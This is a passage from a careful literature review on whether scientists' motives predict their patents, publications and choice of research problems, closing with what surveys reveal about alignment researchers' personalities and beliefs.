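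Motives had little to do with hours worked. Researchers who rated challenge one standard deviation higher worked only about 35 minutes more a week. Sauermann and Cohen's estimates imply that, for someone working the average week, 35 more minutes would bring roughly 2 percent more patents. Caring about independence or salary made no detectable difference to hours.

People may misreport their hours. Nearly three in ten reported exactly 40 hours, which looks like a default answer. Sauermann and Cohen dropped those people, then dropped those whose hours had changed by more than five between the surveys, and then looked at men alone in case women underreport. Motives predicted patents each time, and hours never explained the link. These checks could still miss uncounted work, such as thinking about a problem in the shower.

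Sauermann and Cohen conclude that motives act through what they call the character of effort, meaning how people spend their hours and how well they think during them. They draw on psychologists who argue that people who enjoy a task explore more widely, while people preoccupied with security consider fewer solutions. Among those doing basic or applied research, one standard deviation more concern for job security was associated with about 10 percent fewer patents, but there was no such association among those doing development or design. Motives could also lead people to choose better projects, though the survey didn't cover this.

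They could test whether motives affected output through contact with other scientists. Researchers who had attended a conference or professional meeting in the previous year had about 24 percent more patents. But accounting for attendance again left the coefficients for motives unchanged, and a wish for challenge or independence did not predict who attended.

Sauermann and Cohen infer that motives affect the character of scientists' effort by eliminating other explanations, so the inference is only as good as their list of alternatives. They ruled out hours and, less firmly, conferences. The remaining effect could come from curiosity or good judgement about projects, but it could also come from talent. If talented people both like challenges and produce more patents per hour, the coefficient for challenge would remain after controlling for hours even if the motive had no effect on output.

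### Comparing colleagues in the same company

Companies that pay a bonus for each patent application may attract people who care about money, so in a comparison across companies, the effect of the bonus could look like an effect of caring about money.

Sauermann and Cohen added firm fixed effects, which compare researchers only with others in the same company. They could do this for the 1,163 people who had at least one colleague in the sample. Among these, one standard deviation more interest in salary was associated with 20 percent more patents without the fixed effects and 10 percent more with them. For challenge and independence, the figure fell from 28 to 23 percent.

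About half of the link between wanting a high salary and research output came from differences between companies, as one would expect if companies that pay for patents attract people who want the money. Most of the link between output and wanting challenge and independence holds among colleagues who face the same policies. Sauermann and Cohen treat the estimates that compare scientists across all companies as an upper bound, and those that compare colleagues within a company as a lower one. The lower estimates may be too low because they leave out any benefit a company gains by choosing to hire curious people. Neither estimate is a true bound if ability explains part of the link, since colleagues differ in ability too.

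The regression also estimates how much researchers' patent counts differ beyond chance after accounting for the predictors. Adding motives lowered this estimate from 2.11 to 2.06, while adding the company lowered it from 1.97 to 1.26. The company variables added about 180 terms, which would lower the estimate somewhat even if companies didn't matter. But the gap is large enough to suggest that where a researcher works has far more to do with her patent count than her stated motives do.

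### More patents or better ones

A count of patents treats a trivial improvement and a breakthrough alike. In *Taste for science, academic boundary spanning, and inventive performance of scientists*, Arts and Veugelers (2020) instead examined how novel and influential the patents were. They matched survey answers from company researchers with doctorates to the researchers' publications and patents. They found that researchers with a strong taste for science, defined as being motivated by challenge, autonomy and contribution to society, produced more novel and more influential patents.

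In Arts and Veugelers's study, contribution to society is among the motives of the better inventors, whereas in Sauermann and Cohen's it made no difference. The simplest explanation is that Arts and Veugelers combined it with two motives that do predict patents. Sauermann and Cohen's own correlations show that a combined score can predict patents even when one of its components does not. If their researchers' ratings of challenge, independence and society were standardised and added together, the total would correlate with patents at about 0.04. That is close to the correlation for challenge alone, although the correlation for society alone is −0.01.

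The results may also differ because the studies measure different outcomes. Somebody who wants to help society may file no more patents than her colleagues but work on inventions that others build on. Sauermann and Cohen's data give this idea little support, since people who cared more about society had slightly fewer patents that reached the market (a correlation of −0.06). But a patent can influence later inventors without making its owner any money, and Sauermann and Cohen did not measure influence.

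Arts and Veugelers found that people with a strong taste for science wrote more papers with academic scientists, which partly explained why their patents had more impact. According to an earlier version of the study, *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance of Scientists*, this collaboration did not explain the novelty of their patents. Perhaps people who care about society seek out academics more. Of the seven motives that Sauermann and Cohen studied, caring about society had the strongest raw correlation with going to conferences, at 0.11, though the link was no longer distinguishable from zero after they allowed for the other motives.

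The two studies also differ on money. Sauermann and Cohen found that a desire for salary went with more patents, while Arts and Veugelers found that people with a strong taste for salary and career had less impact. These people also worked less with academics, and the disadvantage disappeared once Arts and Veugelers took that into account. Academics may supply ideas that make inventions more influential. But they may also prefer to write papers with company scientists who are already doing important work, in which case the collaboration is a sign of good inventions rather than a cause.

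The impact results fit the idea that money produces more patents and curiosity produces better ones, but the commercial results don't. Caring about salary was associated with more commercialised patents as well as more patent applications. Sauermann and Cohen also cite earlier work on European inventors in which those who said that money, career and prestige motivated them had more valuable patents. The inventions that earn money are often not the ones that later inventors cite, and the motives behind them may differ too.

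### Motivation and performance in general

Psychologists have studied the same question in classrooms, offices and sports clubs for decades. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, combined 183 samples with 212,468 people. They estimated a correlation of 0.26 between intrinsic motivation and performance, after adjusting the raw figure of 0.21 for imperfect measurement. In the 42 samples of people at work, the estimate was 0.34.

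Even the raw figure is about four times the correlation that Sauermann and Cohen found. Some of that gap comes from differences in what was measured. Intrinsic motivation in these studies usually means how much a person enjoys a particular task, whereas Sauermann and Cohen asked about lasting preferences for any job. A chemist may love challenge in general but be bored by the compound she is working on. Researchers with doctorates also vary much less in their love of challenge than schoolchildren do in their love of algebra, and a narrow range of answers lowers correlations.

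The estimated correlation also varied with how performance was measured. It was 0.39 for subjective judgments and 0.26 for objective measures such as scores. People who enjoy their work may rate themselves generously, or their enthusiasm may lead supervisors to rate them more highly. A patent count is closer to an objective measure, even when inventors report it themselves.

Cerasoli and colleagues also analyzed the quality and quantity of performance separately. Intrinsic motivation correlated at 0.35 with quality and 0.26 with quantity. They then estimated how much intrinsic motivation and financial incentives each predicted performance with the other held constant, taking the effect of incentives from an older meta-analysis. For quality, the weight was 0.35 for intrinsic motivation and 0.06 for incentives. For quantity, it was 0.24 for intrinsic motivation and 0.33 for incentives.

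This agrees with Arts and Veugelers' finding that a taste for science goes with better inventions, and it is plausible that research, where one good idea is worth many mediocre ones, resembles the quality tasks. But the general estimates mostly describe pupils, because 93 percent of the participants came from schools, and more than half came from a single study. The figure for people at work is more relevant to scientists, though it covers all kinds of jobs.

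### Whether pay crowds out interest

If interest matters so much for quality, paying people for results could do harm by weakening the interest they already had in the work, which is called crowding out. In the standard experiment, people do an enjoyable task, some of them for a reward, and the researcher then measures how long they continue in their free time after the reward has stopped. Those who had expected a reward often continue for less time, as if the task had become something they did for pay.

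In *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, Gerhart and Ledford (2013) doubt that pay does much to reduce intrinsic motivation at work, calling the danger "more smoke than fire". One reason for doubt is that an afternoon's experiment differs from a career in which everybody expects a salary. Cerasoli and colleagues add that most of the evidence that rewards crowd out intrinsic motivation comes from tasks that were fun to begin with, while many real jobs are not. This objection is weaker for scientists, many of whom chose research because they liked it, so their work may resemble the experimental tasks more than most jobs do.

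The meta-analysis gives some support to both sides. Across the samples, people who got incentives were about as intrinsically motivated as people who didn't (a correlation of 0.06). But intrinsic motivation was much lower when incentives depended directly on performance, as with payment per item, than when the link was loose, as with an ordinary salary (a correlation of 0.78 between sample averages).

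That correlation is startlingly high, which is a reason for caution. It comes from comparing whole studies, and only 8 samples had the looser kind of incentive. Studies that pay people per item may also use duller tasks, so the difference in interest could have existed before anyone was paid.

Crowding out can also mean that interest matters less to performance when money is at stake, whether or not interest itself declines. Cerasoli and colleagues found that intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at 0.30 where incentives were direct and at 0.45 where they were indirect. A bored worker on piece rates has a good reason to keep going, so his boredom affects his output less. But the correlation was 0.27 without any incentives, so it was no lower with direct incentives than with none. The researchers had not predicted this and call for a theory to explain it.

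Irsova's meta-analysis of economics experiments found that financial incentives had a weak effect on performance even in the laboratory, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This gives little reason to expect much from paying for performance. The money may do little, or it may crowd out enough enjoyment to roughly offset the extra effort it attracts. The weak total effect is consistent with both explanations.

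Sauermann and Cohen say their study can't test whether pay harms inventive people, though it is sometimes read as evidence that it doesn't. They measured how much people care about money and had no data on how anyone was paid. Among their researchers, caring about salary was practically unrelated to caring about challenge, so a person can easily have both motives. The study doesn't show what a patent bonus would do to such a person's curiosity. If crowding out works as the experiments suggest, a bonus per patent would be riskier than a good salary, but this is an inference from other kinds of work.

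### Professors' publications

University researchers' careers rarely depend on patents, so studies of them count papers and citations. *Predicting Research Productivity in STEM Faculty* (Stupnisky, Larivière and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 651 science, technology, engineering and mathematics professors at ten American universities in February 2020. It measured autonomous motivation, which combines enjoying research with thinking it valuable, and controlled motivation, which means doing research for rewards or out of guilt.

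Stupnisky and colleagues found that researchers whose autonomous motivation was one standard deviation higher, about half a point on a five-point scale, had 11.6 percent more publications and 22.6 percent more citations over three years. Controlled motivation had comparatively little effect. Stupnisky and colleagues took the publication and citation counts from bibliographic records, so respondents who exaggerated could not have inflated both their motivation and their output.

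Citations rose by about twice as much as publications, but part of that rise reflects the larger number of papers. Citations per paper rose by roughly 10 percent, so by this rough calculation motivation was associated about equally with more papers and with better-cited ones. The larger rise in citations therefore doesn't show that motivation improves quality more than quantity.

Believing that research is valuable is similar to wanting to contribute to society, and here it is part of a score that predicts output. But as with Arts and Veugelers, the score also includes enjoyment, so we can't tell from the total which part predicts output. A professor may also value her research because it adds to knowledge or because her discipline values it, without thinking about benefits to society.

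Other studies of academics mostly link interest in the work to higher research output, but their findings on rewards conflict. Horodnic and Zait (2015) matched a survey of Romanian academics in economics and business with official university records, and found that intrinsic motivation was associated with more research and extrinsic motivation with less. *Russian scientists’ motivation and research performance issue*, a 2022 survey of 551 scientists, found that wanting independence at work had a substantial effect on performance. Among entrepreneurship researchers, recognition and financial rewards were associated with more output, but intrinsic motives were not.

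A desire for rewards may predict output in some places and not others because universities reward different things. Where a paper brings a bonus or a promotion, people who want money have a reason to write papers. Where pay depends on seniority, or outside consulting pays better than research, they have a reason to spend their time elsewhere. If so, the effect of wanting money depends on what the university rewards, while people who enjoy research have a reason to do it wherever they work. This would fit the steadier results for intrinsic motives, but none of these studies tested it by varying the rewards.

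### Whether the motives come first

All of these studies compare people who already differed, and success may have shaped the motives they report. Sauermann and Cohen tried to guard against this by using motives from 2001 and patents from 2003.

The order of motives and patents is less clear than those dates suggest. The 2003 survey asked about patents from the previous five years, and roughly three of those years came before the researchers rated their motives, so some of the patents that the motives supposedly predicted already existed. Sauermann and Cohen found that people with more patents didn't change their ratings between the surveys, which is evidence against ratings adjusting quickly to success. But success early in a career could have shaped the answers long before 2001.

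The theory that Stupnisky and colleagues use practically predicts that success in research increases motivation. According to the theory, people come to enjoy an activity when they feel competent at it, and in their data professors who felt competent were more motivated. A professor whose papers do well has good reason to feel competent. Motivation and success probably increase each other, and a single survey can't show how much of the correlation is due to each effect.

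### Whether the motives stand in for ability

Sauermann and Cohen got practically the same results for motives whether or not they controlled for the quality of the programme where each researcher earned a doctorate. But programme quality did not significantly predict patents in the full sample, so it may have been a weak measure. When Sauermann and Cohen removed the 39 most prolific inventors, it did predict patents, and they were reassured that the measure works for ordinary researchers.

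A programme's quality is still a poor measure of its graduates, because those from the same department vary greatly. Sauermann and Roach found that doctoral candidates who rated their own ability highly also put a higher price on publishing, so ability and the taste for science probably go together to some extent.

The correlation that Sauermann and Cohen observed between love of challenge and patents is only 0.05, small enough that differences in ability could easily explain all of it. Suppose that some talent the survey doesn't capture correlates at 0.2 with love of challenge and at 0.25 with patents, neither of which is far-fetched. Those two links would produce a correlation of 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05, even if love of challenge had no effect on patents.

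### What a patent count measures

Companies patent some inventions, keep others secret and ignore the rest. Researchers with funding from the US Department of Defense or NASA reported only half as many patent applications as otherwise similar colleagues. They were probably not half as inventive, and Sauermann and Cohen suggest that they were less free to disclose what they had found.

Counts of patent applications can overstate managers' output, because subordinates may name their managers on applications to which the managers contributed little. When Sauermann and Cohen included only people with at most one subordinate, the link between application counts and the motives of challenge and independence became somewhat stronger, so these courtesy credits can't explain it.

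In a company that pays a bonus for each patent application, the researchers most motivated by salary have the most reason to file for every minor improvement. Firm fixed effects remove the average effect of the bonus but not this difference between colleagues. The 10 percent that remains may therefore reflect more applications rather than more invention, although the link with commercialised patents suggests that at least some of it reflects real invention.

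### Who is left in research

Sauermann and Cohen's sample contains only people who worked mainly on research and development in companies in both 2001 and 2003. It leaves out those who had moved to sales, management or a university by 2003. If their reasons for leaving were related to both their motives and their success, the link measured among those who stayed could be too strong or too weak.

An invented example shows how. Suppose 100 researchers love a challenge and 100 are indifferent to it. In each group, half produce five patents and half produce one, so both groups average 3 and motives make no difference. Then 20 of the unsuccessful enthusiasts leave in frustration, while all the indifferent researchers stay. The remaining enthusiasts average 3.5 patents and the others still average 3. A survey at that point would find that researchers who love a challenge have 17 percent more patents.

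The opposite is just as easy to imagine. If the enthusiasts stay despite failure because they enjoy the work, and 20 of the unsuccessful indifferent scientists leave for better-paid jobs, the indifferent would average 3.5 and the enthusiasts 3. A real benefit of motivation could then disappear from the data. Nobody can tell which happened without knowing who left.

Studies of professors have the same gap, since they cover only people who obtained a university post. The gap is widest in Walker and Fenton's interviews with 36 highly productive professors, which Stupnisky and colleagues cite. These professors often named fun, enjoyment and passion as the main reason for their productivity, but the interviews left out professors who enjoyed research just as much and published very little.

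## Whether motives predict which problems scientists choose

Counts of patents and papers show how much scientists produce, but not why they chose one question over another. Motives could affect that decision, called problem choice, even if they had no effect on output. Two equally productive biologists might spend their careers on different questions because one loves puzzles and the other wants to cure a disease.

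### Three problems and two researchers

A simple model shows when this would happen. Suppose a researcher gives each problem a score of

*a* × *I* + *r* × *R* + *b* × *B*

where *I* is how interesting she finds the problem, *R* is the recognition she expects from it, allowing for the chance that she fails or that somebody beats her to it, and *B* is the benefit she expects it to bring to other people. The weights *a*, *r* and *b* are her motives. She works on the problem with the highest score.

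In an invented example, Nadia is driven by puzzles and Owen by a mission. Both put a weight of 0.3 on recognition. Nadia puts 0.6 on interest and 0.1 on benefit to others, while Owen puts 0.1 on interest and 0.6 on benefit. They give the same ratings, from 0 to 10, to the three problems open to them.

| Problem | Interest | Recognition | Benefit | Nadia's score | Owen's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
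| How an odd bacterial protein folds | 9 | 4 | 1 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| How a common infection resists drugs | 5 | 4 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| What a famous cancer protein does | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Both scientists choose the cancer protein because it brings so much recognition, even though it is neither the most interesting problem nor the most useful. A survey that compared their motives with their projects would find no connection.

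If a rival lab then gets ahead on the cancer protein, the expected recognition falls from 9 to 6, and the problem scores only 6.0 for each of them. Nadia moves to the folding problem and Owen to drug resistance. Their motives are the same as before, but the changed incentive makes the difference between them visible.

Nadia and Owen would also agree if the most interesting problem were also the most useful. If the odd protein turned out to come from a dangerous hospital infection, and its benefit rose from 1 to 9, it would score 7.5 for both.

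People with the same motives can also choose different problems. A third biologist might have the same weights as Owen but believe that hospitals already control the resistant infection fairly well, and so rate the benefit of studying it at 5 instead of 8. After the rival lab gets ahead, she stays with the cancer protein because it scores 6.0 for her and drug resistance scores 4.7. An observer who knew only their projects might think Owen cared more about patients, when the two actually disagree about how well hospitals control the infection.

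If Owen wants people to benefit and doesn't mind who helps them, he should count only the benefit he adds. Several labs are working on the cancer protein and may well succeed without him. If this lowers his rating of the benefit from 6 to 5, the cancer protein scores 6.3 for him and he moves to drug resistance, even though his rating of the recognition hasn't changed. The same change leaves Nadia where she is, with a score of 6.8. In theory, then, a mission should make people avoid crowded problems more than a love of recognition does.

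The model leaves out a good deal, including that scientists usually work on several problems at once and that a grant committee or an employer may rule out the problem with the highest score. Still, it implies that a direct test would have to record the scientists' motives, the problems they could have worked on, what they believed about each, and which one they chose. Published studies have recorded parts of this and measured links between motives and types of work, but the link between motives and the choice of a particular problem is still inferred.

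### Matching people to a mission

An organisation's mission could affect what people work on by affecting which organisation they join. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Besley and Ghatak modelled workers who care about their employer's mission, such as doctors who want to save lives and researchers who want to advance knowledge.

Each employer in the model has one project, which either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, *e*, is a number from 0 to 1 that equals the chance of success, and it costs her *e*²/2. Her employer can't observe how hard she works, so it pays her a basic wage and adds a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds. Success may also give her a satisfaction worth *θ*, which is larger if she shares the employer's mission. She gets the most out of the job by choosing

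*e* = *b* + *θ*

so a dollar's worth of satisfaction makes her work exactly as hard as a dollar of bonus. An employer who gains *π* from success will therefore pay a smaller bonus to someone who believes in the mission. If the employer values success more than she does, and she has no good offer elsewhere, its most profitable bonus is

*b* = (*π* − *θ*) / 2

The table works this out for an employer that gains $60,000 from success, with money in units of $100,000, so that *π* is 0.6.

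| Worker | Value she puts on success | Bonus | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the employer's mission | $30,000 | $15,000 | 45% |
| Would prefer a somewhat different mission | $10,000 | $25,000 | 35% |
| Cares only about money | $0 | $30,000 | 30% |

The worker who believes in the organisation's mission earns the smallest bonus and succeeds most often. Besley and Ghatak point out that bonuses and productivity can therefore be negatively correlated across mission-driven organisations, even though a larger bonus would still make any given worker try harder.

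The gain in effort disappears when workers have good alternatives. Suppose each of the three can get a job elsewhere that is worth $12,500 more to her than the basic wage. To keep her, the employer has to offer terms under which she succeeds half the time, whatever her mission. The believer then gets a bonus of $20,000 and the worker who cares only about money gets $50,000, but both put in the same effort.

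Besley and Ghatak also show that workers and employers will tend to sort themselves by mission, because a pair who agree can always produce more than a pair who don't. A biologist who cares about malaria should therefore end up at a malaria institute, which would narrow the range of problems she works on. But the basic model doesn't predict which of the institute's hundreds of possible problems she picks, from the genetics of mosquitoes to the design of bed nets, because workers in the model decide only how hard to work on a project that comes with the job.

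In one extension of their model, Besley and Ghatak let the mission be any point between 0 and 1, and assume that each side is less satisfied the further the mission is from its ideal. They give the example of a school curriculum that can be more or less religious. For a research institute, 0 might be the basic biology of the malaria parasite and 1 might be trials of a vaccine. Suppose the institute's ideal is 0.2 and the scientist's is 0.6. If they can write the mission into her contract, the best mission in Besley and Ghatak's example is halfway between, at 0.4. The institute compromises because she will work harder for a smaller bonus when the mission is closer to her ideal. If they can't write it into the contract, the institute hires her and then pursues its own ideal of 0.2.

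A scientist's motives can change the direction of research even when her employer sets it, but only if the employer has to motivate her and can commit to keeping a promise.

Agreement on a mission also makes an organisation more conservative, because people who joined for that mission lose motivation when it changes. Donors who pay for a change of direction can reduce motivation in the same way. If scientists behave like the workers in Besley and Ghatak's model, an institute whose scientists believe in its mission might be slow to abandon a problem that is no longer worthwhile. This is an inference from the model, which Besley and Ghatak did not test on scientists.

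### Academics who patent

The best evidence that scientists who want to help others tend to do different work comes from academics who apply for patents. University scientists can usually have a good career without patenting, so it is more of a choice for them than for company researchers, who are expected to patent. *Not in the job description* (Cohen, Sauermann and Stephan, 2020) used panel data on over 2,000 American academics to study why some do commercial work. Earlier research concentrated on recognition, challenge and money as motives, and the paper added the desire to have an impact on others.

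Cohen and colleagues began with their own model, in which an academic divides her effort between traditional research and commercial work, such as developing an invention or dealing with a company that wants to license it. Either may help her career and bring other things she wants, such as income, challenge or social impact. The same effort can also serve both purposes. They give the example of research that identifies a target in the cell involved in colon cancer, which could be both an important paper and a valuable invention. The distance between the two kinds of work, *φ*, is 1 if they have nothing in common and close to 0 if they almost coincide.

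If an academic cares one point more about her career, her commercial effort changes by

(*c* − *φ* × *t*) / 2

where *c* is what a unit of commercial effort does for her career and *t* is what a unit of traditional research does for it. Suppose *c* is 1 and *t* is 2. In a field such as physics, where theory is far from any product, *φ* might be 1, and the ambitious academic does half a unit less commercial work. In engineering, *φ* might be 0.25, and she does a quarter of a unit more. The same motive therefore pushes people in opposite directions, depending on the field.

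To test this, Cohen and colleagues used importance ratings from 2001 and patent applications reported in 2003, as Sauermann and Cohen had done for company researchers. They analysed life scientists, physical scientists and engineers separately. The table compares academics whose ratings of a motive were one point apart but who were alike in the other measured ways, including their number of publications. It shows the difference, in percentage points, in their chance of having applied for at least one patent. Standard errors are in brackets.

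| Motive, one point stronger | Life sciences | Physical sciences | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to society | +8.9 (2.0) | +4.2 (2.1) | −1.5 (4.1) |
| Challenge | −1.3 (3.2) | 0.0 (4.8) | +18.6 (4.9) |
| Income | +0.7 (2.3) | +6.3 (3.3) | +0.7 (3.7) |
| Advancement | +0.5 (2.1) | −2.6 (3.0) | +6.7 (3.0) |

Among life scientists, only the wish to contribute to society was associated with patenting. Those who cared one point more about it were 9 percentage points more likely to have applied for a patent, a large difference given that only 16 percent of the university scientists in Sauermann and Stephan's study had done so. They also applied for more than twice as many patents. Among engineers, challenge was the motive that stood out.

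Ambition for advancement was related to patenting roughly as the model predicts. Engineers who cared more about advancement were more likely to have patented. Among physical scientists, each extra point of ambition went with only about half as many patent applications, though not with a clearly lower chance of having applied for one. When Cohen and colleagues compared only engineers at the same university, the link between ambition and patenting was no longer clear. They suggest that some universities count patents towards promotion, which would explain the original link.

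Among life scientists, unlike company researchers, the wish to contribute to society was clearly connected with patenting. A likely reason, which neither study tested, is that academic life scientists can choose whether to patent, while company researchers have to file patents whether or not they care about society. If so, motives predict behavior best among people who can decide what to do.

Engineers don't fit this explanation as neatly. They have the same freedom, yet those who cared about society were no more likely to patent. Perhaps ordinary engineering research already seems useful enough to them. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a true difference of 6 points in favour of the socially minded.

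As with the company researchers, success might have shaped the academics' motives. Cohen and colleagues checked whether academics who had patented later changed their ratings. Of 24 comparisons, two were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance. Both were in the life sciences, where academics who had patented came to care slightly less about society and challenge. Over those two years, at least, this is the opposite of what we would expect if patenting had led them to claim nobler motives.

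The financial incentive to patent seemed to matter much less. Universities give inventors a share of the income from their patents, and this share had little consistent relationship with how much academics patented. To find out why, Cohen and colleagues telephoned 25 randomly chosen scientists and engineers. All of them knew that their university had a policy for sharing income, but only five knew the size of the share. Another five guessed too low, and fifteen had no idea, so its size could hardly have influenced them.

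Cohen and colleagues measured the link between motives and a type of activity, but they did not observe anybody choosing a problem. For example, two biologists could study the same target in colon cancer, and only the one who wants patients to benefit might bother to patent it. The university's technology transfer office, which handles inventions, also helps decide whether a patent application goes ahead.

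On the other hand, biologists can't patent all of their research, and some of the people interviewed said theirs had no commercial potential. Academics who get a patentable result have often been working on a question that could produce one, so part of the 9 points may well come from problem choice. To find out how much, a researcher would have to look at what the academics studied as well as the patents they filed.

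### Risky work and applied work

A scientist's attitude to risk should also affect what she works on. Suppose a safe problem has an 80 percent chance of bringing 5 units of recognition, and a bold one has a 20 percent chance of bringing 20. The expected recognition is 4 units for both, but a cautious scientist will prefer the safe one. Tolerance of risk can therefore lead scientists who want the same rewards to choose different problems, though it isn't strictly a motive.

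Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,357 professors at about 150 American research universities for *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research*. Bertolotti and colleagues seem to have used the same survey to find out how much salary professors would give up for research funding, so the two studies' samples are probably not independent. Professors rated from 0 to 10 how risky they thought their research was and how risky their peers would think it, and Myers and colleagues averaged the two ratings.

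They then searched a long list of characteristics for the best predictors. A computer repeatedly drew a random half of the professors and picked the characteristics that predicted the answers in that half. Characteristics it picked again and again are unlikely to be flukes. Three of the strongest were the share of time spent raising money, the willingness to take risks in private life, and a focus on generating hypotheses instead of testing them.

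Being bold in their private lives may lead scientists to do bolder research. But people who like to think of themselves as daring may describe both their private lives and their research that way, as Myers and colleagues acknowledge. The link between fundraising and risky research is just as ambiguous. Professors who spend a lot of time raising money may have to pay part of their own salary from grants, so their research may feel risky because their income depends on it. Or ambitious projects may cost more and therefore require more fundraising.

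Myers and colleagues also placed each professor on a scale from basic to applied research, which they call the Bohr–Edison score after the physicist Niels Bohr and the inventor Thomas Edison. The score combines answers to several questions, such as whether the professor's work was meant to result in articles, books, tools or products, and whether it was for other academics, policymakers, businesses or the general public. Mathematics and physics were towards the basic end, and agriculture, law and medicine towards the applied end.

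Here too, willingness to take risks in private life was among the best predictors, and professors who were more willing did more applied work. Boasting is a less convincing explanation this time, because a professor who says she writes for policymakers isn't claiming to be brave. Myers and colleagues note that entrepreneurs also tend to be more tolerant of risk. Professors who do more applied work also earn more, except at the far end of the scale, so the money may attract some of them.

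The score describes a type of work, so two medical professors could have identical scores even if one studies malaria and the other baldness. It is also based on the professors' own reports rather than an outsider's reading of their papers.

The score also includes a professor's intended audience, which is close to a motive. A professor who writes mainly for policymakers probably wants to influence policy, but Myers and colleagues count her audience as part of the work to be explained. Their analysis therefore can't show whether people who want to be useful choose applied work. It does suggest that such intentions last, since older professors had much the same intended audiences as younger ones, though they wrote more books and fewer articles. But the survey compared people of different ages at one time, so the similarity may also reflect who stayed in academia.

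### Scientists' ratings of new ideas

Asking scientists to judge particular ideas comes closer to showing how they choose problems. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, mainly to test how well AI systems propose hypotheses. They collected 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An AI model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, and 26 AI systems proposed hypotheses to solve it without seeing the authors' own. Each participating author received five of the proposals for their own paper.

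The 6,749 scientists who took part, about one for every 18 papers, rated how novel, feasible and likely to be true each idea was, and how willing they would be to adopt it. Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's ratings with one another, so a habit of giving high marks does not affect the comparison.

Scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues scored resemblance by comparing the meaning of two texts, with identical texts scoring 1. When an idea scored 0.1 higher, scientists rated their willingness to adopt it about 0.13 points higher on a scale from 1 to 9, even if they thought it no better than the others. They also judged such ideas more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. With the effects of these judgments included, the total was roughly 0.23 points for each 0.1 of resemblance, a small but consistent preference.

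Some of the scientists' preference for ideas close to their own hypothesis is reasonable. They had already researched the hypothesis and written a paper on it, so they often had evidence for it, which would make similar ideas seem more likely. But this doesn't explain why they still preferred similar ideas among those they thought equally likely to be true. That preference may come from pride, or from the convenience of ideas that suit the methods and equipment they already have.

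The scientists also preferred safe ideas. Each extra point they gave an idea for likelihood of being true raised their willingness to adopt it by 0.31 points, compared with 0.12 for each extra point for novelty. Likelihood mattered most in biology and medicine and least in social science, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments in the life sciences.

Several motives would lead scientists to prefer safe ideas, so this preference is not necessarily a sign of careerism. Someone who wants recognition needs a result that will hold up, and so does someone who wants to help patients, because a false hypothesis about a disease will not lead to a cure. Bao and colleagues did not ask the scientists about their motives, so we cannot tell from the ratings which of these motives explain the preference.

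Each scientist had already chosen a problem, and the five ideas were competing answers to it, so the responses don't show how scientists choose problems. Scientists could also say they would adopt an idea without committing to it. Because all the ideas came from AI systems, some responses may reflect feelings about AI. More senior scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas, although they rated their quality no lower.

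Still, if the preference for familiar ideas extends to problems, which is an inference, it would affect which ones scientists choose. Suppose Nadia and Owen have both spent ten years on the cancer protein, and this familiarity adds one point to its score. After the rival lab gets ahead, the protein scores 7.0 for each of them instead of 6.0. That is higher than Nadia's 6.7 for the folding problem and Owen's 6.5 for drug resistance, so both keep working on the protein. Their different motives would then have no visible effect, possibly for years, and would matter mainly on the rare occasions when a scientist starts afresh, such as when choosing a doctoral topic or moving to a new employer.

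*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) compared the topics that professors published on before and after tenure, so unlike the surveys, its data show their actual choices. Professors typically continued some earlier topics while trying new ones, and almost never switched completely. Work that was unusual for science as a whole became more common and success rates fell, as one would expect if job security lets people take more risks. But there was no obvious sharp break at tenure, so some of the change may have come with age or experience.

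If tenure did cause the change, it did so as an incentive, because it removes a penalty for failure and doesn't require anyone to want different things. A professor may have switched to a topic she had wanted to study for years but hadn't dared to, or to one that a funder happened to be paying for. Researchers can't tell which from publication records without some measure of what she wanted.

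## What surveys show about the motives of alignment researchers

Hardly anyone has tried to measure alignment researchers' motives. A search in October 2026 found no survey that asked them to rate challenge, independence, salary and contribution to society, as the National Science Foundation asks people with doctorates to do. It also found none that asked how much pay they would give up to publish or choose their own projects. Existing surveys cover their personalities, their beliefs about AI and the jobs they later took.

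Researchers' beliefs about AI risk don't establish their motives. In the model of problem choice, *b* was how much Owen cared about benefiting other people, and *B* was how much benefit he expected a problem to bring. A survey question about whether AI could cause a catastrophe measures something like *B* for alignment research. Two researchers can agree that the danger is enormous while one works on alignment to prevent it and the other because the problems are interesting and jobs are available.

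### The AE Studio survey

In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported the results in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. The survey began with questions about age, politics and career. Respondents then filled in standard psychological questionnaires on personality, moral values, self-control and willingness to take risks. Finally, they said how far they agreed with statements about the field and guessed how far other alignment researchers would agree.

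Most respondents were under 30, and 84 percent were men. About 55 percent called themselves politically progressive, and four people called themselves conservative. Roughly 40 percent had been involved in alignment for two years or more, and 18 percent said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation.

Respondents generally doubted that alignment research was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. More than 60 percent supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. Most did not expect AGI within five years. These opinions are more than two years old, and expectations about when AGI will arrive in particular may have changed, because AI systems have improved so much since then.

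None of the questions asked people why they did alignment research. The closest was a questionnaire on moral values, where respondents scored high on compassion, which covers fairness and care for the vulnerable. Berg and colleagues think a wish to prevent catastrophes probably explains this. But no other scientists answered the same questions, so we can't tell whether alignment researchers are more compassionate than cancer researchers.

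The personality results have the same problem. Alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on neuroticism (sensitivity to negative emotion), openness to new ideas, conscientiousness and extraversion. Berg and colleagues suggest that neuroticism may be part of what attracts people to AI safety. That may be true, but one would expect openness and conscientiousness in researchers in any field.

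The survey also measured how people choose between money now and more money later. More than 70 percent were extremely patient, which Berg and colleagues see as natural in people who care about the long-term future. However, patience with one's own money differs from concern for future generations, and people who chose years of study over a salary have probably already shown a lot of patience.

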